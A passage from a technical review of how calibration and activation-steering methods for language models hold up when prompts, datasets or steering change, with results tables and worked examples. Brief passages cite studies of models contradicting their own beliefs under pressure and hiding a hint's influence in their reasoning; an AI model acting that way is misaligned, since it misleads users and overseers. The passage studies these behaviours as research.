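| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The borrowed temperature made two models worse and two better, and it did as well as the matching temperature only for OLMo. Temperature scaling is a baseline here for a competing method, so the exact size of the loss may be unreliable, but the results agree with those of Ma and colleagues.

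A calibrator fitted on one dataset can work on another when the model errs in the same direction on both. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets and applied each calibrator to all three without refitting. Calibrators fitted on another dataset occasionally beat those fitted on the test dataset itself. The paper's explanation is that a dataset with a stronger, more consistent bias produces a more decisive correction, which helps on other datasets where the model errs in the same direction. Semantic uncertainty, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, transferred best of the confidence signals tested.

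### Steering vectors on new prompts

Tan and colleagues tested in 2024 whether vectors survive a change of prompt. They built each vector from plain prompts or from prompts with an instruction, then applied it where a different instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The instruction stood either in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, or before the user's question. They compared the transferred vector $v_A$ with a vector $v_B$ built for the new prompts:

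$$\text{relative steerability}=\frac{\text{slope of }v_A\text{ on the new prompts}}{\text{slope of }v_B\text{ on the new prompts}}$$

The slope again measures how strongly steering acts, so a value of 1 means that steering lost no strength. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones, but the effect was weaker on average, especially for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

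Rewording the prompts used to build the vector matters less than one might expect. In 2025, Braun and colleagues compared seven types of training prompt. All seven moved the average answer the right way and none was clearly best, although the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which used 250 training and 500 test examples per dataset, also found that no prompt type was clearly best.

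Two other recent tests are more encouraging. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested honesty vectors for Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. With their strengths unchanged, three steering methods raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known or provided facts and smaller on less familiar scenarios, such as statistics.

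*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge in their reasoning that a hint in the prompt had influenced them. The vectors for Gemma-3 12B also worked on other hints and datasets, but steering had little effect on Qwen-3.5 9B even on the original ones. Similarity between vectors did not reliably predict transfer. One of Gemma's vectors worked on other datasets although its direction did not match the vectors for those datasets, and Qwen's vectors were moderately similar across datasets despite having almost no effect.

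These four groups of experiments measured behaviour, not calibration. A vector that still moves confidence in the right direction may move it too far or not far enough, leaving the model miscalibrated. The overconfidence circuit that Zhao and colleagues found was largely the same across datasets, which is encouraging, but shared components don't guarantee that one steering strength will suit every level of accuracy. CORAL's probe improved calibration on four new benchmarks, but it does not steer the model.

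### Steering for another purpose

A developer may calibrate a model first and later steer it to be more truthful or more cautious. Whether the calibrator still works depends on how the steering vector changes the model's confidence and accuracy, and few studies have tested this.

The clearest evidence comes from tests of Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), the truthfulness method that Miao and colleagues compared with CORAL. Ren and colleagues used ITI as a baseline and found that on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy remained competitive but calibration became significantly worse. On Mistral-7B, both deteriorated severely. The Gemma result is more worrying for a system that combines steering with recalibration, because a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration.

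A calibrator fitted before steering will fail if steering changes the model's accuracy at a given confidence score. Worse raw calibration doesn't prove that this has happened. Steering may only have moved answers to scores where the model was already overconfident, and the calibrator would correct those as before. Ren and colleagues' comparison doesn't include applying the old calibrator to the steered model, which would show whether it still works.

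The original paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), measured how far steering moved the model's next-token probabilities from those of the unsteered model, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure can help limit the change, but it does not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

Truthfulness steering can also change which questions the model answers, because a refusal such as "I have no comment" is never false. With ITI, Llama 2 7B refused 31% of the time, according to *IDEEA*. Suppose the model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 70 of them are right, and steering replaces 30 of the 100 with refusals. If the refusals replace right and wrong answers in proportion, 70% of the remaining answers are still right, and a calibrator that maps 0.9 to 0.7 is still correct. If they replace only wrong answers, all 70 remaining answers are right, and the calibrated confidence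 of 0.7 is 30 points too low.

The sentiment control of Nikas and colleagues showed that not every vector disturbs calibration, but side effects are hard to predict from the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second suppressed the first. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A small cosine similarity between a truthfulness vector and a confidence vector is therefore weak evidence that steering towards truthfulness will leave confidence unchanged.

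### What to check when the inputs change

The calibrator will probably fail before steering does. Harder questions are enough to make it fail, even if steering works exactly as before, and any change in the effect of steering can also make it fail. Several studies support this prediction by showing that calibrators fail on new data, but the tests of steering vectors did not measure calibration. No study has tested both methods on the same change of questions and compared how much worse each became.

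The calibrator is also the easier part to repair. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were enough for substantial improvements. More examples would be better for detecting a problem, because with only 50, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 7 points, and a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy could easily be chance.

Monitoring confidence scores without labeled answers can miss a drop in accuracy. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" for both easy and hard secret words, although its accuracy was about 29% on the words used for fitting and 15% on the test words.

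ECE is also not enough to check the steering. Suppose steering B from the earlier example stops working on new questions, and accuracy is still 60%. Every confidence stays at 0.9, and the old Platt calibrator maps it to 0.57, so the ECE is only 0.03. But AUROC has fallen from 0.71 to 0.50, and the Brier score has risen from 0.20 to 0.24, the same as recalibration alone would give.

A new calibrator cannot recover that loss, so the check has to compare the recalibrated steered and unsteered models again, with both calibrators fitted on the new examples.
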